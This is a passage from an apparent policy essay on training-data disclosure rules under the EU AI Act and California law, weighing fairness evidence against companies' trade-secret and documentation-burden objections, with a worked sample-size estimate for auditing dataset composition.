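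This fits the main purpose of the EU summary, which is to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights. A list of websites is more useful for that than a table of skin tones. But as a result, the EU's public summary contains little about fairness, while the evidence on bias that Article 10 calls for goes mostly to regulators. A job applicant rejected by a hiring system cannot read the company's examination of its data or any table of results by group unless the company chooses to publish them.

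Even the public disclosures may take time to improve. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found in December 2025, four months after the EU duty began, that training data was still among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Most of the models it scored were probably still within the grace period, so the finding is a baseline for measuring the law's effect rather than evidence that the law has failed.

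### Trade secrets and burden

Companies object that such disclosure gives away valuable information. Developers can spend years on expensive experiments to decide which sources to use and how to filter and combine them. In December 2025, xAI sued to block California's law, arguing that it forces the company to surrender trade secrets without compensation and to speak against its will. A long list of sources may also invite copyright lawsuits, which gives companies another reason for secrecy.

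The objection is strongest for a detailed recipe, and lawmakers have partly accepted it. California requires only a high-level summary, and the EU template lets companies describe licensed data in general terms. The objection is much weaker for the information that matters most for fairness. A competitor would learn little about building a better model from the fact that 4% of a dataset's medical images show dark skin, or that a model's error rate on those images is 20%. Companies may instead withhold such figures because they could become evidence in a discrimination case. That risk is real, and regulators could reduce it by reviewing some results confidentially, as Article 10 allows. But avoiding liability for an unfair product is a poor reason to withhold the figures from the people the product affects.

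Companies also argue that they use too much data for documentation to be practical. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues agree that it would be infeasible to document every page of Common Crawl, which many developers use and which contains text from over a billion web pages.

But most fairness questions do not require documenting every item. To estimate a share of about 4% to within one percentage point, a developer needs a random sample of roughly 1,500 items (1.96² × 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,475), whether the collection has a million items or five billion. People could label that sample in a few days. Very small groups would need larger samples, and labellers cannot reliably tell a person's ethnicity from a photograph or a writer's gender from a web page. Labelling properties that people can see or read, such as skin tone, language or dialect, is a modest burden for any company that can afford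 to train a general-purpose model. The burden is heavier for a start-up, which may have to label its own images and then find more patients to fill the gaps.
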